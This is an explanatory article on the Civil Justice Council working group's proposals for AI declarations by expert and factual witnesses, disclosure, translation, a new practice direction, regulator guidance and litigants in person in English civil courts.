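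The guidance also covers AI use that a signed declaration can easily miss. Experts often rely on junior colleagues, so the Academy of Experts tells them to find out whether anyone on their team has used AI. It also warns them to be "slow to conclude that they are not using AI", because AI is now built into search engines and document-review software.

The Expert Witness Institute asked its members for their views by 5 April. According to Mosby, it wanted to know whether guidance on AI for experts should be left to their professional bodies, and what experts should do if those bodies gave inconsistent advice. This could be a practical problem for a surgeon who answers to a medical regulator and also belongs to the Academy and the Institute. Guidance from the courts would at least give all experts in civil cases the same starting point.

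Sir Geoffrey Vos, the chair of the CJC, spoke at the Institute's annual conference on 19 June, while the working group was still preparing its final report. Mitra (2026) reports in *EWI Annual Conference 2026* that he said the proposed rule excluded administrative uses because much AI use was already invisible and uncontroversial. He considered it unacceptable to use AI to produce a whole report, but distinguished this from using it for parts of one. He contrasted the English approach with that of New South Wales, where experts need the court's permission to use generative AI to draft a report.

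### What the group recommended in October

According to Local Government Lawyer, the group supported transparency for experts in its summer update, then recommended in its final report a specific declaration where AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of an expert's report. The declaration should contain enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively", as quoted by Legal Futures. Carolino gives the group's reasons as transparency and a level playing field; the group had also cited a level playing field in February.

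The group therefore moved from asking what experts did with AI to asking what effect it had on their evidence, as it did for witnesses of fact. An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar tax relief, and then works from the legislation, would probably have had to mention the chatbot under the February proposal. Under the October proposal, she would have to mention it only if the explanation affected what she wrote. This change removes some of the trivial declarations that worried the Bar Council and deals with the group's own doubt about whether experts should have to disclose research.

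How much AI influence an expert must disclose is less clear. Local Government Lawyer mentions no minimum, whereas So describes the rule as covering AI that produced or informed a significant part of the report. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, used much wider language at Bond Solon's conference on 6 November. She warned experts to expect searching cross-examination if they did not properly indicate uses that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" the content of their evidence. On her wording, a search engine's AI summary that led an expert to a useful article might count. The drafters of the rule need not adopt advice given in a speech, but experts would be unwise to assume that they will choose something narrower.

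In the family case *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker acting as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to generate a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and an addendum report. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and could not give the evidence considerable weight. The CPR do not govern family proceedings, but a civil judge could easily take the same view.

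### Where the declaration will go, and whether to name the tool

The published accounts differ slightly on where the new requirement belongs. Carolino reports that the group wants to amend the CPR to add the declaration, and to revise the guidance for experts as well. The EWI also lists two separate recommendations, a new declaration and good practice guidelines on AI in the 2014 *Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims*. But So describes the rule itself as part of the amended guidance. The first two accounts are more likely to be right, since an obligation meant to bind every expert would be weaker if it appeared only in guidance.

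None of them specifies whether the declaration would still go in the statement of truth in paragraph 3.3, as the group first proposed, or elsewhere in Part 35 or PD 35. The Bar Council's first objection depends on where it goes. A separate declaration would preserve the statement of truth's existing function, though an expert who gave a false account of their AI use in either place would face serious consequences.

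The group had proposed that experts should always identify the AI tools they used, but it seems to have largely reversed that position. According to So, Smith said in November that the group envisaged a declaration that might include the expert's methodology, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, "exceptionally although not always", the tool. This is the opposite of what the Bar Council asked for, and it would avoid most of APIL's difficulties with in-house and confidential software.

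The change is defensible because a product's name may reveal little when its maker updates it every few months, and it is usually more useful to know what the expert asked the tool to do and how they checked the answer. But sometimes the choice of tool matters a great deal. The Academy of Experts notes that a tool trained on medical literature is likely to help a medical expert more reliably than a general-purpose chatbot, and the other side cannot raise that point if it does not know which kind the expert used. If experts are to name the tool only in exceptional cases, the revised guidance should explain what those cases are.

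The new guidance matches what both the Bar Council and APIL requested, and the narrower trigger partly meets the Bar Council's third objection. Press accounts of the final report do not attribute either change to the responses. The group itself had asked in February whether the existing guidance for experts was sufficient.

Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing now. According to So, she advised them to check, when they receive their instructions, whether they can use AI at all, because data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules might prevent it. She said they should then discuss any intended use with the instructing solicitor, even if the instructions do not mention AI.

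### A surgeon's report under both versions

Suppose the warehouse worker who injured her back is claiming against her employer, and the two sides jointly instruct an orthopaedic surgeon. He has to say whether lifting the load caused her injury. Her medical records run to 900 pages. His hospital has approved an AI tool that keeps patients' data confidential, and the solicitors on both sides have agreed that he can use it. (If he uploaded the records to a public chatbot, he would be doing something the Academy of Experts classes as prohibited.)

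The expert examines the worker and dictates his findings to transcription software. He would not have had to explain this under the February version, and he need not declare it under the October version as long as the transcript is accurate.

Next, the tool condenses the records into four pages. It leaves out a visit to her GP three years before the accident, when she complained of pain in the same part of her back. The surgeon reads only the summary and writes that she had no relevant history. Vos had warned the experts' conference about this kind of mistake. According to Mitra, he said a one-page summary is likely to be accurate, but a language model is more likely to miss the point as it takes in more material.

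Under the February proposal, the surgeon would have had to disclose that he had used AI for the summary and name the tool. The sentence "I used [the product] to summarise the claimant's medical records" would have been enough. The employer's solicitor would still not have known whether the surgeon had read the records himself.

The October version also requires a declaration, because the summary influenced what he wrote about her history. This time he has to give enough detail for others to test his evidence. If that includes his method, as Smith envisages, he should say that he relied on the summary without reading the full records. The employer's solicitor would then have an obvious reason to go through the GP's notes and put a written question to the surgeon about the earlier visit. The product's name would have helped the solicitor much less. The surgeon might also realise, while writing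 the declaration, that he ought to read the records before signing it.

He then asks the tool to draft his opinion on causation. It produces three fluent paragraphs concluding that the lift probably caused the injury. He agrees with them, changes a few words and puts them in his report. He would have to disclose this under either version, but disclosure would not make it acceptable. Vos's distinction between part of a report and the whole does not help much here, because the parties needed a surgeon for these three paragraphs. If he cannot explain in his own words why the lift caused the injury, the judge may give his opinion little weight, as the judge in *Cornwall* did with the social worker's evidence.

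The two versions differ most if he writes the opinion himself and only then asks the tool to argue against it, like the survey respondent with the debating board. If he found its arguments unconvincing and changed nothing, the February version would still have required him to explain this use, because it was not administrative. Under the October wording he probably has nothing to declare, because the tool has not affected his report. If he changes "almost certainly" to "probably" because of its arguments, he does have to declare the use, and the change could affect how much the employer offers to settle the claim.

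Only the surgeon knows which of these happened, and after several months he may not remember whether he had doubts before consulting the tool. If he has kept his first draft and his prompts, as the Academy's advice on records would suggest, he can compare the two versions of his opinion before signing and show them to the court if anyone asks.

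## Disclosure, translation, naming the tool and permission to use AI

Several of the February questions went beyond the four kinds of document. The working group asked whether parties should state how they had used AI to search for documents, whether a machine could translate a witness statement, and whether anyone who declares AI use should have to name the product. It also asked whether the courts should have a power to permit particular uses, and whether "artificial intelligence" was a clear enough term to put in a rule. In October the group proposed few new obligations in these areas. It made guidance on disclosure depend on another working group's review, rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their tools, and did not recommend requiring parties to ask for permission.

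### Searching for documents

At the disclosure stage, each side must reveal even the documents that damage its own case. The other side can then usually inspect them, unless they are privileged. Each side has to make a reasonable search, and how far it must look depends on the case and the court. In the claim over the wet cement, the supplier might have to search its emails and hand over one in which a depot worker admitted leaving the tarpaulin off the lorry.

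A large company may hold millions of emails, far too many for its lawyers to read. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark each document in a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the sample to predict which of the others are relevant. The lawyers then check some of the predictions and correct any errors. The Civil Justice Council dated the courts' acceptance of this method to *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*, a decision of Master Matthews in the High Court in 2016.

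Newer programs can search by context, and a lawyer can instruct them in ordinary language. The Council thought Master Matthews's main concerns, the scope and quality of the search, still applied. But it expected detailed prompts to raise the further question of how far a party should have to show its opponent the prompts, how it tested and refined them, and the sample documents it used for testing. People also do less of the work than before, because although they must first test and validate the search, AI can then carry out the final exercise without them.

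The group nevertheless saw no pressing need to require a section on AI in disclosure lists or statements, in which a party sets out what it has found and how it searched. Anecdotal evidence suggested that parties were cooperating, and the group knew of no dispute about AI in disclosure that had needed a court to intervene. It consulted on the idea only because such a requirement was possible.

The lack of disputes is only partly reassuring. Suppose the supplier's solicitor asks a program for every email about the late delivery. The email about the tarpaulin doesn't mention the time, so the program leaves it out, and the buyer receives a set of documents with no visible gap. Because he doesn't know the email exists, he can't look it up as he could a false citation.

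The Bar Council was less comfortable than the group. It expected parties to litigate over whether particular tools were appropriate, as datasets grew and people tried new ways of handling them. It therefore saw "a case for addressing the use of AI in disclosure lists/statements", which would give the parties a basis for resolving such issues. It did not ask for a rule, because barristers in different fields would probably disagree, and suggested that a separate process might address the question.

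The Bar Council did not specify how much detail the statement should contain. The buyer would learn very little if the supplier's list stated only that AI had helped with the search. If it also included the prompt, his solicitor would see that nobody had searched for emails about rain or tarpaulins. But the supplier's lawyers might well object to handing over their prompts, which could reveal what they thought mattered in the case.

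The judiciary had already set up a separate working group to review PD 57AD, the practice direction on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure in England and Wales where to next on the AI journey*, the group surveyed the industry at the end of 2025, asking whether PD 57AD needed changes to keep up with technology-assisted review and AI, and whether a best practice guide would help. Mondaq expects some disagreement over how much human oversight a large and complex disclosure exercise needs.

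The CJC's working group left the subject largely to that review in its final report. It wanted the new practice direction to include guidance on AI in disclosure, but "subject to the outcome of the deliberations of the disclosure review working group", as quoted by Legal Futures. This goes slightly further than its position in February, when it thought only that guidance might eventually be necessary. Leaving the subject to the review also matches the Bar Council's suggestion of a separate process, but the PD 57AD review had started before the consultation opened, and Legal Futures does not link the two.

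Waiting makes sense, because two bodies drafting at once could easily produce inconsistent rules about the same search. But PD 57AD does not apply to most civil claims. When the injured warehouse worker sues in the County Court, her employer searches for accident records under the general disclosure rules in CPR Part 31. Even if the review produces excellent guidance on prompts for commercial cases, someone will have to decide how much of it suits an employer with a few hundred emails.

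### Translating a witness statement

A party that files a witness statement in a foreign language must also provide a translation. The translator must sign the original and certify that the translation is accurate. Both requirements are in paragraph 23.2 of PD 32, which the Civil Justice Council's February paper miscites as PD 23. The Bar Council's response gives the correct reference.

Suppose the driver who delivered the cement speaks only Polish and writes that the bags were "podobno" wet, meaning that somebody told him so. If a translation program omits the word, the English will read "the bags were wet", and the judge will take hearsay for something the driver saw himself. A competent translator who compared the two texts would notice the omission.

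The group first asked about human translators who use AI. It suggested that no further enquiry was needed if the translator was prepared to sign for the translation's accuracy. The Bar Council agreed and saw no reason for a rule, because whoever certifies a translation is accountable for it, however it was produced. APIL, however, wanted both translators and experts to make a declaration.

In its second, bolder suggestion, the group asked whether the rule should allow publicly available machine translation if the party identified the tool and the other parties were entitled to check the translation by using such a tool themselves. The group did not want to discourage people without lawyers who could not afford a translator. Although it had excluded litigants in person from the review, this proposal would have covered them. It also consulted on a version that would allow only lawyers to use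 machine translation and require them to name the tool, but thought this "unduly restrictive".

The Bar Council wanted no such change without a proper technical analysis of the tools' reliability. It said reliability might differ between products, languages and subjects, and that it was unclear whether the tools could handle nuance or what biases they might introduce. The court can also assess a human translator's qualifications and competence. The Bar Council saw no reason why a similar process should not be available for machine translations that no human translator has checked, but did not explain how it would work.

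It was equally unconvinced by the version for lawyers only. A solicitor who speaks no Polish can judge a translation from Polish no better than a litigant in person can, even though her professional duties give her a strong reason to be careful.

The group's proposed safeguard, letting the other side run the original through a tool, is weaker than it looks. If the buyer's solicitor puts the driver's statement into the same program the supplier used, it may well leave out the same word. That would confirm that the supplier copied the output faithfully, but not that the translation was right. A different program might produce a different translation, which would alert her to a possible problem, but she would still need a Polish speaker to tell her which was correct.

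Courts and tribunals already have to deal with such evidence. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses how an immigration tribunal treated a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated, including the letter's weight as evidence and the need to check documents before filing them. Tribunals have their own procedural rules, but a civil judge would also have to decide how far to trust an uncertified translation.

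Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer mention no recommendation on translation in the final report. Unless all three left one out, a person must still certify the translation under the existing rule. Carolino's account also suggests that translators will not have to declare their use of AI, because the group opposed all declarations except those for witnesses of fact and experts.

That outcome is hard on a litigant who cannot afford a translator. But the new declaration for witnesses of fact makes the translator's certificate more important, because only the certificate covers the translation. The driver could write his statement in Polish without AI and truthfully declare that. If a machine then translated it, the judge would read AI-generated text under a declaration that AI had not influenced the statement. The driver could not correct the English version because he cannot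 read it.

### Naming the tool

In February the group proposed that experts should identify their AI tools, and asked whether every declaration about AI should also name the tool used. The purpose would be to verify that "a recognised and trusted AI model" had done the work. The Civil Justice Council saw the benefit for transparency, but thought guidance might achieve this just as well as a rule would. It worried that naming a product might seem to shift responsibility for the content from the lawyer to the tool.

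The Bar Council wanted nearly every declaration to name the AI tool, so that others could assess its reliability. It called AI tools "simply electronic processes" and reasoned that opponents need to know which process was used if they want to question it. It allowed a possible exception for skeleton arguments that carry the New South Wales wording. In those documents, a lawyer has confirmed that the authorities are genuine and relevant, so how the lawyer found them matters less.

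This argument is in tension with other parts of the same response. The Bar Council also said that, at the technology's current stage, nobody could clearly distinguish reliable tools from unreliable ones, and that barristers had no consensus about individual research products. If so, a judge can't do much with a product's name at the foot of a document, because there is no agreed list of trusted models to compare it with.

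The tool's name could still be useful later. Suppose the maker of a transcription program announces that for two weeks in March it sometimes dropped the word "not". Anyone who knew which program had produced a witness statement could check it against the recording. A solicitor's own file would work almost as well as a public declaration, if she had noted which tool she used and when.

APIL's concerns about confidential and in-house software are a reason not to require people to name the AI tool they used. A court could protect confidential information by limiting who sees it, but that would require an application and a hearing about software, even when the dispute has nothing to do with software.

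The concern about responsibility is weaker, because a barrister who names her research tool still owes the court the same duties. The group's point was that a line such as "prepared with the assistance of" a well-known product might reassure a busy reader more than it should, or give a careless lawyer something to blame. Naming the lawyer in the same sentence would remove most of that risk.

The final report rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify the tools they have used, according to Local Government Lawyer, which gives no specific reason. The simplest explanation is that the group had already decided against a general declaration by lawyers, which left nowhere to name the tool, and naming it would itself have disclosed the use of AI. The decision also fits the group's focus on what AI does to a document, and the concern it raised in February about shifting responsibility.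 None of the published accounts shows whether commercial confidentiality influenced the decision.

The Bar Council's loss on this point was largely limited to expert reports. It had argued for naming tools only where the rules required a declaration, and it opposed declarations on pleadings and skeleton arguments. A witness of fact will declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of the statement, so there is usually no tool to name. Expert reports are the one place where the group recommended a declaration of actual AI use and the Bar Council's argument applies in full. The group's deputy chair has said that experts might have to name the tool only exceptionally.

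### A power to permit and a duty to ask

The last of the February questions was whether there should be a rule allowing the court to let a party use AI for a specific purpose, and if so, whether it should be general or limited to certain uses. The Civil Justice Council accepted that such a rule might be unnecessary, because a party could already apply for permission, but thought an express provision might still help.

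A power of this kind lets a party who is unsure whether a use of AI is acceptable get an answer in advance, while everyone else can carry on without one. A duty to ask would instead ban any use of AI until the court had agreed to it. New South Wales has a limited version of this. Its practice note allows parties, in exceptional cases, to seek the court's leave to use AI to prepare an annex or exhibit to a witness statement, and they must give detailed information about what they intend to do.

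A general duty to get permission would have been a drastic change in England. A solicitor who wanted a chatbot to put 40 emails in date order would have had to apply to the court, and the other side could have opposed the application. Because AI is now part of ordinary office software, the courts would have had to handle a huge number of applications or accept that most people were ignoring the rule.

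According to Carolino, the final report did not recommend requiring parties to apply for permission to use AI when preparing material for civil proceedings. The group had not proposed that duty in the first place. Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer do not mention the power, which the group may have dropped or included in a recommendation that none of them describes.

The Bar Council had told the group that it could not answer the question comprehensively or reliably, and that the courts should consider each use of a specific technology case by case. Judges would do roughly that if they had such a power, but the Bar Council did not say whether the rules should provide one.

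If there is no express power, the people most affected will probably be those with an unusual reason for using AI. For example, a witness who has lost much of her speech after a stroke might type three or four words and use a program to turn them into a full sentence. In February the group classed accessibility software as administrative, but only if it did not generate substantive content, and this program arguably does. She might therefore be unable to make the October declaration, even though she could hardly give written evidence without the program.

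Her solicitor would want a decision well before the trial, while there was still time to record an interview or find another method. In the group's view, she could apply for that decision without a new rule. But a rule would make the option clear to her and set out what the judge should consider.

In disclosure, for example, the Civil Justice Council expects parties to ask judges if they can use increasingly innovative tools to find documents. The judge can then look at the particular program and how the party proposes to test it, which is much easier than deciding in the abstract whether AI is acceptable.

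### What counts as AI

All these proposals depend on the term "AI", which is hard to define. The Civil Justice Council said it was concerned with systems said to perform tasks that require "intelligence", such as reasoning, problem solving and learning, and particularly with generative AI. It acknowledged considerable technical debate about what counts as AI, but suggested that the term might be clear enough in this context and asked consultees whether they agreed.

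When asked directly, the Bar Council said the term AI was sufficiently clear for the purposes of the consultation, which mainly concerned generative AI. But one of its reasons for opposing new rules for skeleton arguments was "the lack of a clear and workable definition" of AI. Both positions can be partly right. ChatGPT is clearly AI, so a rule about chatbots needs no elaborate definition, but so many research and drafting tools now include some AI that a rule about everything a barrister does on a computer would need one.

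The Bar Council cited the definition of an AI system published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and said 47 governments had adopted it. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, uses its input to infer how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition also covers systems with different levels of autonomy and different capacities to adapt after deployment. The European Union's AI Act uses a definition largely derived from this one.

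That definition suits laws about AI in general better than it suits rules about witness statements. It covers chatbots, which generate content, and the software in *Pyrrho*, which predicts whether a document is relevant. It arguably also covers modern spelling checkers, which infer from a sentence which word the writer meant and recommend it. If the CPR required a declaration for every use of AI in this sense, the requirement would apply to most of the administrative uses that the group wanted to leave alone.

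The Bar Council thought that a tool's reliability mattered more than "niceties of definition". The group instead recommended a "functional, risk-based approach", as quoted by Legal Futures. According to Local Government Lawyer, the proposed rules would focus on whether AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of a document. On that approach, a spelling checker that only corrected spelling would not need to be declared, whether or not it counts as AI, because it had no effect on the substance.

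The test based on function still leaves a need for a definition, because the declaration for witnesses of fact refers to an "AI tool". Suppose a law firm uses an online form for minor injury claims. An injured worker selects "back" and "three weeks" from two menus, and the program inserts a sentence that a lawyer wrote in advance: "I had pain and stiffness in my back for three weeks, which disturbed my sleep." The program has influenced the substance of her evidence, because she never mentioned her sleep. But it only follows fixed instructions and few people would call it AI, so she could truthfully sign the declaration.

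If the firm later replaced the form with a language model that produced the same sentence, she could not sign. The sentence would damage her evidence just as much in either case, and she would probably not know that the software had changed. PD 32 already requires the statement to be in her own words where practicable, whichever version of the form the firm uses. Her solicitor should therefore ask her about her sleep in both cases, without first having to find out how the program works.

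## The new practice direction, professional regulators and litigants in person

In February the working group regarded guidance on AI as a job for lawyers' professional bodies, and it left litigants in person (people who conduct their cases without a lawyer) out of its review. By October it was asking for a practice direction setting out in one place what the courts expect of lawyers who use AI, and it recommended urgent work on litigants in person. The practice direction would mostly repeat duties lawyers already have, but litigants in person have no professional duties, so the courts would have to decide almost afresh what to expect of them.

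### A rule that contains guidance

The final report kept lawyers and their regulators as the starting point but, according to Legal Futures, also proposed a practice direction to supplement their work. The group's own definition of rules includes practice directions, so this is formally a new rule, though much of what the group wants in it is guidance.

According to Carolino, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's practice direction should take a functional and risk-based approach to AI. It should consolidate and clarify how the court currently treats accuracy, verification and responsibility when lawyers use AI, explain the existing sanctions for misuse, and give guidance for specific contexts, such as preparing witness statements and disclosure.

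Under a functional approach, rules depend on what a program did to a document, not which program it was. In the dispute over the wet cement, a solicitor could use one chatbot to put 40 emails in date order and to write the site manager's account of the delivery. A rule about chatbots would treat the two uses alike. The proposed rules would also depend on the risk to the proceedings, according to Local Government Lawyer. The list of emails poses little risk because anyone can check it against the emails, but nobody can check the account against the site manager's memory.

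The Bar Council preferred a case-by-case approach, which would have started from each tool's technology and inherent weaknesses. In its own guidance, it similarly tells barristers to understand how a tool works before deciding whether, and how far, to use it. That is good advice for choosing software, but a practice direction written that way would need revising whenever a product changed. Carey reported that the Law Society preferred regulatory action that took account of "the levels of risk attached to AI use". This is closer to the October wording, though none of the press accounts attributes that wording to the Law Society.

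### What would change for a lawyer

The High Court confirmed in *Ayinde* that a barrister who relies on an invented case already breaches her professional duties. A practice direction would not make that breach any worse. Lawrence Akka KC, who chairs the Bar Council's IT panel, concluded from the existing code of conduct alone that barristers must carefully check anything AI produces.

A practice direction would mainly change where a barrister finds her duties and how specific they are. At present she has to piece them together from the Bar's code, a High Court judgment, the Bar Council's guidance and a document the judiciary wrote for judges. The solicitor who instructs her starts from a different code. Both codes forbid misleading the court, but that rule does not specify how much checking is enough. A practice direction could require whoever writes a skeleton argument to find each case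 on an authoritative database and read the passage they rely on. Looking up the reference alone would not reveal that a chatbot had misdescribed a genuine case.

It could also deal with documents that pass through several hands. Suppose the solicitor's research software produces a note citing six cases, a trainee forwards it, and the barrister assumes someone at the firm has read them. Both lawyers are responsible for what reaches the court, so each can easily assume the other has checked. Requiring the named lawyer either to check the cases personally or to know who did would be more useful than another reminder not to mislead the judge.

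The practice direction might also give judges a more direct way to impose a sanction. Under rule 3.4 of the CPR, a court can strike out a statement of case if a party has not complied with a practice direction. A judge could then treat an unchecked pleading as a breach of the court's own requirements, without first deciding whether the lawyer had broken a professional code. This depends on the practice direction giving instructions, because a lawyer can hardly breach general advice.

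The practice direction could duplicate the professional codes, and the Bar Council opposed new rules on statements of case partly because of this risk. If the practice direction paraphrases the codes, lawyers may argue about unintended differences between them. The Rule Committee could avoid most of this by referring to the codes and adding only what they lack.

In July, according to Local Government Lawyer, the working group considered the existing professional frameworks "sufficient" for pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents, and saw no current need for additional formal requirements. Weightmans described a strong consensus on this among respondents. A practice direction that only restates existing duties is consistent with that view, but it is unclear why one would be needed.

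The best answer is the Bar Council's concern about AI literacy, even among lawyers. A duty to check AI output does little if a solicitor does not realise that AI wrote the summary above her search results. The October recommendation matches what the Bar Council asked for in April, though neither Legal Futures nor Carolino links the practice direction to any consultation response.

### Sanctions

The group wants guidance on existing sanctions and, as far as the press accounts show, has proposed no new ones. The Civil Justice Council's February paper took its list of the court's powers from *Ayinde*, and some of those powers can be used only against lawyers.

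| Power | What it does | Could a court use it against a litigant in person? |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonition | Criticises the lawyer openly, usually in a judgment | A judge can criticise a litigant, who has no professional reputation to lose |
| Costs order | Makes a party pay some of the other side's legal costs | Yes |
| Wasted costs order | Makes a lawyer pay for costs that the lawyer's own conduct caused | No |
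| Striking out | Ends all or part of a party's case | Yes |
| Referral to a regulator | Can lead to disciplinary proceedings | No |
| Contempt proceedings | Can lead to a fine or prison | Yes |
| Referral to the police | Can lead to a criminal investigation | Yes |

These powers range from criticism in a judgment to imprisonment, and a lawyer who reads the list learns little about what would happen to her. *Ayinde* itself did not lead to contempt proceedings. Useful guidance would explain what makes a sanction more or less severe. A barrister who discovers a false citation and tells the court the same day should expect more lenient treatment than one who dismisses it as a cosmetic error.

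The guidance should also address who bears the sanction. If a judge strikes out a client's defence because its barrister cited an invented case, the client loses a dispute it might have won, even though it knew nothing about the citation. A wasted costs order would fall on the barrister instead. Striking out makes more sense when the client supplied the false material, or when the defence is not arguable without it.

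Disciplinary bodies are already acting without a practice direction. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reported that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer (a lawyer with a foreign qualification on the SRA's register) who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before it. Striking off is the tribunal's most severe penalty. He was already facing disciplinary charges and had every reason to be careful, so his case is a reason not to expect too much from a clearer list of punishments.

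### What the group asked of the regulators

The SRA regulates solicitors, the Bar Standards Board (BSB) regulates barristers, and the Legal Services Board oversees both. According to Legal Futures, the final report said that the regulators "should explore the possibility of devising and issuing joint guidance". It also said they should make sure that suitable guidance on using AI responsibly is included in professional training requirements and in any compulsory ethics training they later introduce as part of lawyers' continuing competence.

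The group asks regulators only to explore the possibility of joint guidance, so a regulator could decide against it and still have complied. The group could hardly have demanded more, because the CJC advises on civil justice and has no power over the regulators. Local Government Lawyer puts the aim more firmly, reporting that the regulators should work together to promote a consistent approach.

Solicitors and barristers often work on the same document, which is a good reason for joint guidance. If the SRA told solicitors they could rely on a barrister to check the authorities, and the BSB told barristers they could rely on a solicitor's research note, both could follow their guidance without either reading the judgments cited. The practice direction would apply to legal representatives from both professions, so different guidance for each would also be awkward to apply in court.

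The recommendation on training responds more directly than the practice direction to the Bar Council's concern about AI literacy. The Bar Council saw a particular danger in tools that appear to be "thinking" as a person might, when they produce their output by processing text or images. A trainee who asks a chatbot whether a case is genuine may receive an explanation of why it is. Training can show her why she still needs to look the case up, which a practice direction probably could not explain in a sentence.

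The SRA had started work on AI misuse before the final report came out. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Legal Regulator Raises AI Misuse Concerns*, reported in August that the SRA had reminded solicitors and firms of their obligations to use AI safely and responsibly, and that its concerns included hallucinations and data leaks. Two days later Dino (2026), in *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*, reported that the SRA was investigating possible cases and had highlighted inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. Supervision is the most relevant of these to a practice direction, because a partner may sign off a document without knowing how a junior colleague prepared it.

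The BSB has published its own guidance, which Fingerhut explains to new barristers in *A pupil's guide to AI at the Bar*. In its April response, the Bar Council said that the BSB was aiming to provide specific rules on barristers' use of AI tools and was very likely to issue guidance soon. A specific BSB rule would go further than anything the working group wants for pleadings and skeleton arguments, but it would bind only barristers.

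The two regulators acted separately, rather than producing the joint guidance the group had in mind. The Legal Services Board is the obvious body to bring them together because it oversees both. Legal Futures, Carolino and Local Government Lawyer report no response from any of the three regulators, but their articles all appeared within a few days of the final report.

The Law Society had asked for more from the SRA than the group recommended. According to Today's Family Lawyer, the Society wanted clear guidance on how solicitors' duties apply when they use AI to prepare court documents, a review of the SRA's code of conduct, and more clarity and support for solicitors who oversee the use of AI. The group's recommendation on guidance matches the first request, except that the Society asked the SRA to act and the group asked the regulators to consider acting together. None of the press accounts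 mentions a recommendation to review the code.

The October package only partly meets the Law Society's wish for gradual change. The practice direction would mainly restate the existing position on lawyers' own documents, but witnesses of fact and experts would have to make new declarations. If the regulators are slow to act, solicitors may have to explain the witness declaration to their clients before receiving any training on it.

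Shortly before the final report, the Law Society published advice that solicitors remained accountable when they used AI and had to keep their professional competence up to date, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported that firms might sometimes need a client's consent to use AI, and that those charging by the hour should not bill for the time a task would have taken without it. A practice direction on court documents would not normally cover consent and billing, which are matters between solicitors and their clients. This is a good reason to keep professional guidance even if the practice direction works well.

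### Litigants in person

Litigants in person were filing unreliable documents before AI. The Civil Justice Council pointed out in February that even the most scrupulous litigant can get the law wrong, as lawyers sometimes do.

AI has made such mistakes harder to spot. Suppose a self-employed builder bought the wet cement, lost £4,000 and cannot afford a solicitor. If he wrote to the court in his own words that the supplier had broken some law about weather, the judge would see at once that he had misunderstood something. With a chatbot, he can present the same misunderstanding in numbered paragraphs with four case citations, and the judge or the supplier's solicitor then has to look up all four.

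Without the chatbot, however, he might not have claimed at all. He could use it to learn that goods sold in the course of a business generally have to be of satisfactory quality, to organise his account of the delivery and his losses, and to understand the supplier's defence. The group had been reluctant to discourage this kind of help.

The judiciary's guidance of October 2025 recognises that chatbots may be the only source of advice some litigants have, but also that litigants rarely have the skills to verify legal information and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. If a judge suspects that a litigant used a chatbot to write a document, the guidance says it is appropriate to ask about this and about any checks, and to tell the litigant that they are responsible for what they put before the court. The approach is humane and costs the litigant nothing. But it depends on the judge noticing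 the problem, and by then the supplier may already have paid a solicitor to search for the four cases.

There is not much evidence on whether AI helps litigants in person overall. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported on a review which found that people were measuring AI's performance in the justice system by its operational efficiency rather than by whether it helped anyone deal with a legal problem. Supporters of access to justice can point to the builder who would otherwise have given up, but nobody can say with confidence whether such cases are more common than the fictitious citations that concern judges.

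One High Court judge has accepted that litigants in person can reasonably pay for such help. Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reported in November that the winners of a case could claim back £1,488 they had spent on AI software for legal research. They had to pay for it before they knew whether they would win. The builder would be unwise to spend that much on a £4,000 claim. He would probably use a free chatbot, the kind of tool that the judges in *Ayinde* considered unfit for legal research.

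### What consultees wanted

The review did not cover litigants in person, but consultees raised them anyway. The Bar Council thought they needed further specific consideration. It said that unreliable output, especially from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, had caused significant problems for the administration of justice and for consumer protection. Someone who gets bad advice from a solicitor can complain to an ombudsman and may be able to claim against the solicitor's insurance. They would probably find it much harder to get compensation from the maker of a chatbot.

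The Bar Council also pointed out that civil procedure generally treats all litigants the same way. It suggested that the CJC might need to modify that approach if a requirement would work differently for people without lawyers.

The Law Society wanted guidance that made clear what was expected of everyone involved in a court case, including litigants in person, and wanted the courts service's guidance to be simple and accessible. In its July update, the working group supported recognising the "distinct and evolving challenges" that litigants in person posed.

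In October it went further and recommended that the CJC, working with the Rule Committee, consider guidance for litigants in person "as a matter of urgency". Legal Futures reports that the group did so because the consultation responses had called for guidance. Published accounts do not make the same link to the responses for the practice direction or the witness declaration.

In the comments the press reported, the group did not say what the guidance should contain. One possibility is the compulsory declaration the group mentioned in February. Honest people would probably be the most likely to comply, and the judge might then trust them less than an opponent who used the same chatbot without disclosing it.

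A simple instruction might do more good. When the builder files his claim, he could read that AI tools sometimes invent cases, that he can search for judgments for free on the National Archives website, and that he should leave out any case he cannot find. He could follow this without legal training, and his claim about wet cement probably needs no case law anyway. This is a reason to prefer the Law Society's suggestion of guidance from the courts service over another paragraph in a practice direction, which he is unlikely to know exists. Such guidance would not help him notice if the chatbot had misdescribed a real case.

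The Irish Times' *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations* (2026) reported in August that David Barniville, president of the Irish High Court, had issued a single practice direction on AI that warned both lawyers and litigants and would take effect in September. The CJC's approach will take longer because it deals with lawyers first, but it leaves time to work out what an unrepresented person can realistically do, which a warning about costs does not address.

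### Page limits and costs

*Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reported at the start of October that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, thought a strict limit on the length of the document outlining a case would help judges. They were struggling to cope with litigants in person who used AI to draft their claims. None of the three press accounts lists a page limit among the final report's recommendations, so it seems to be his own idea.

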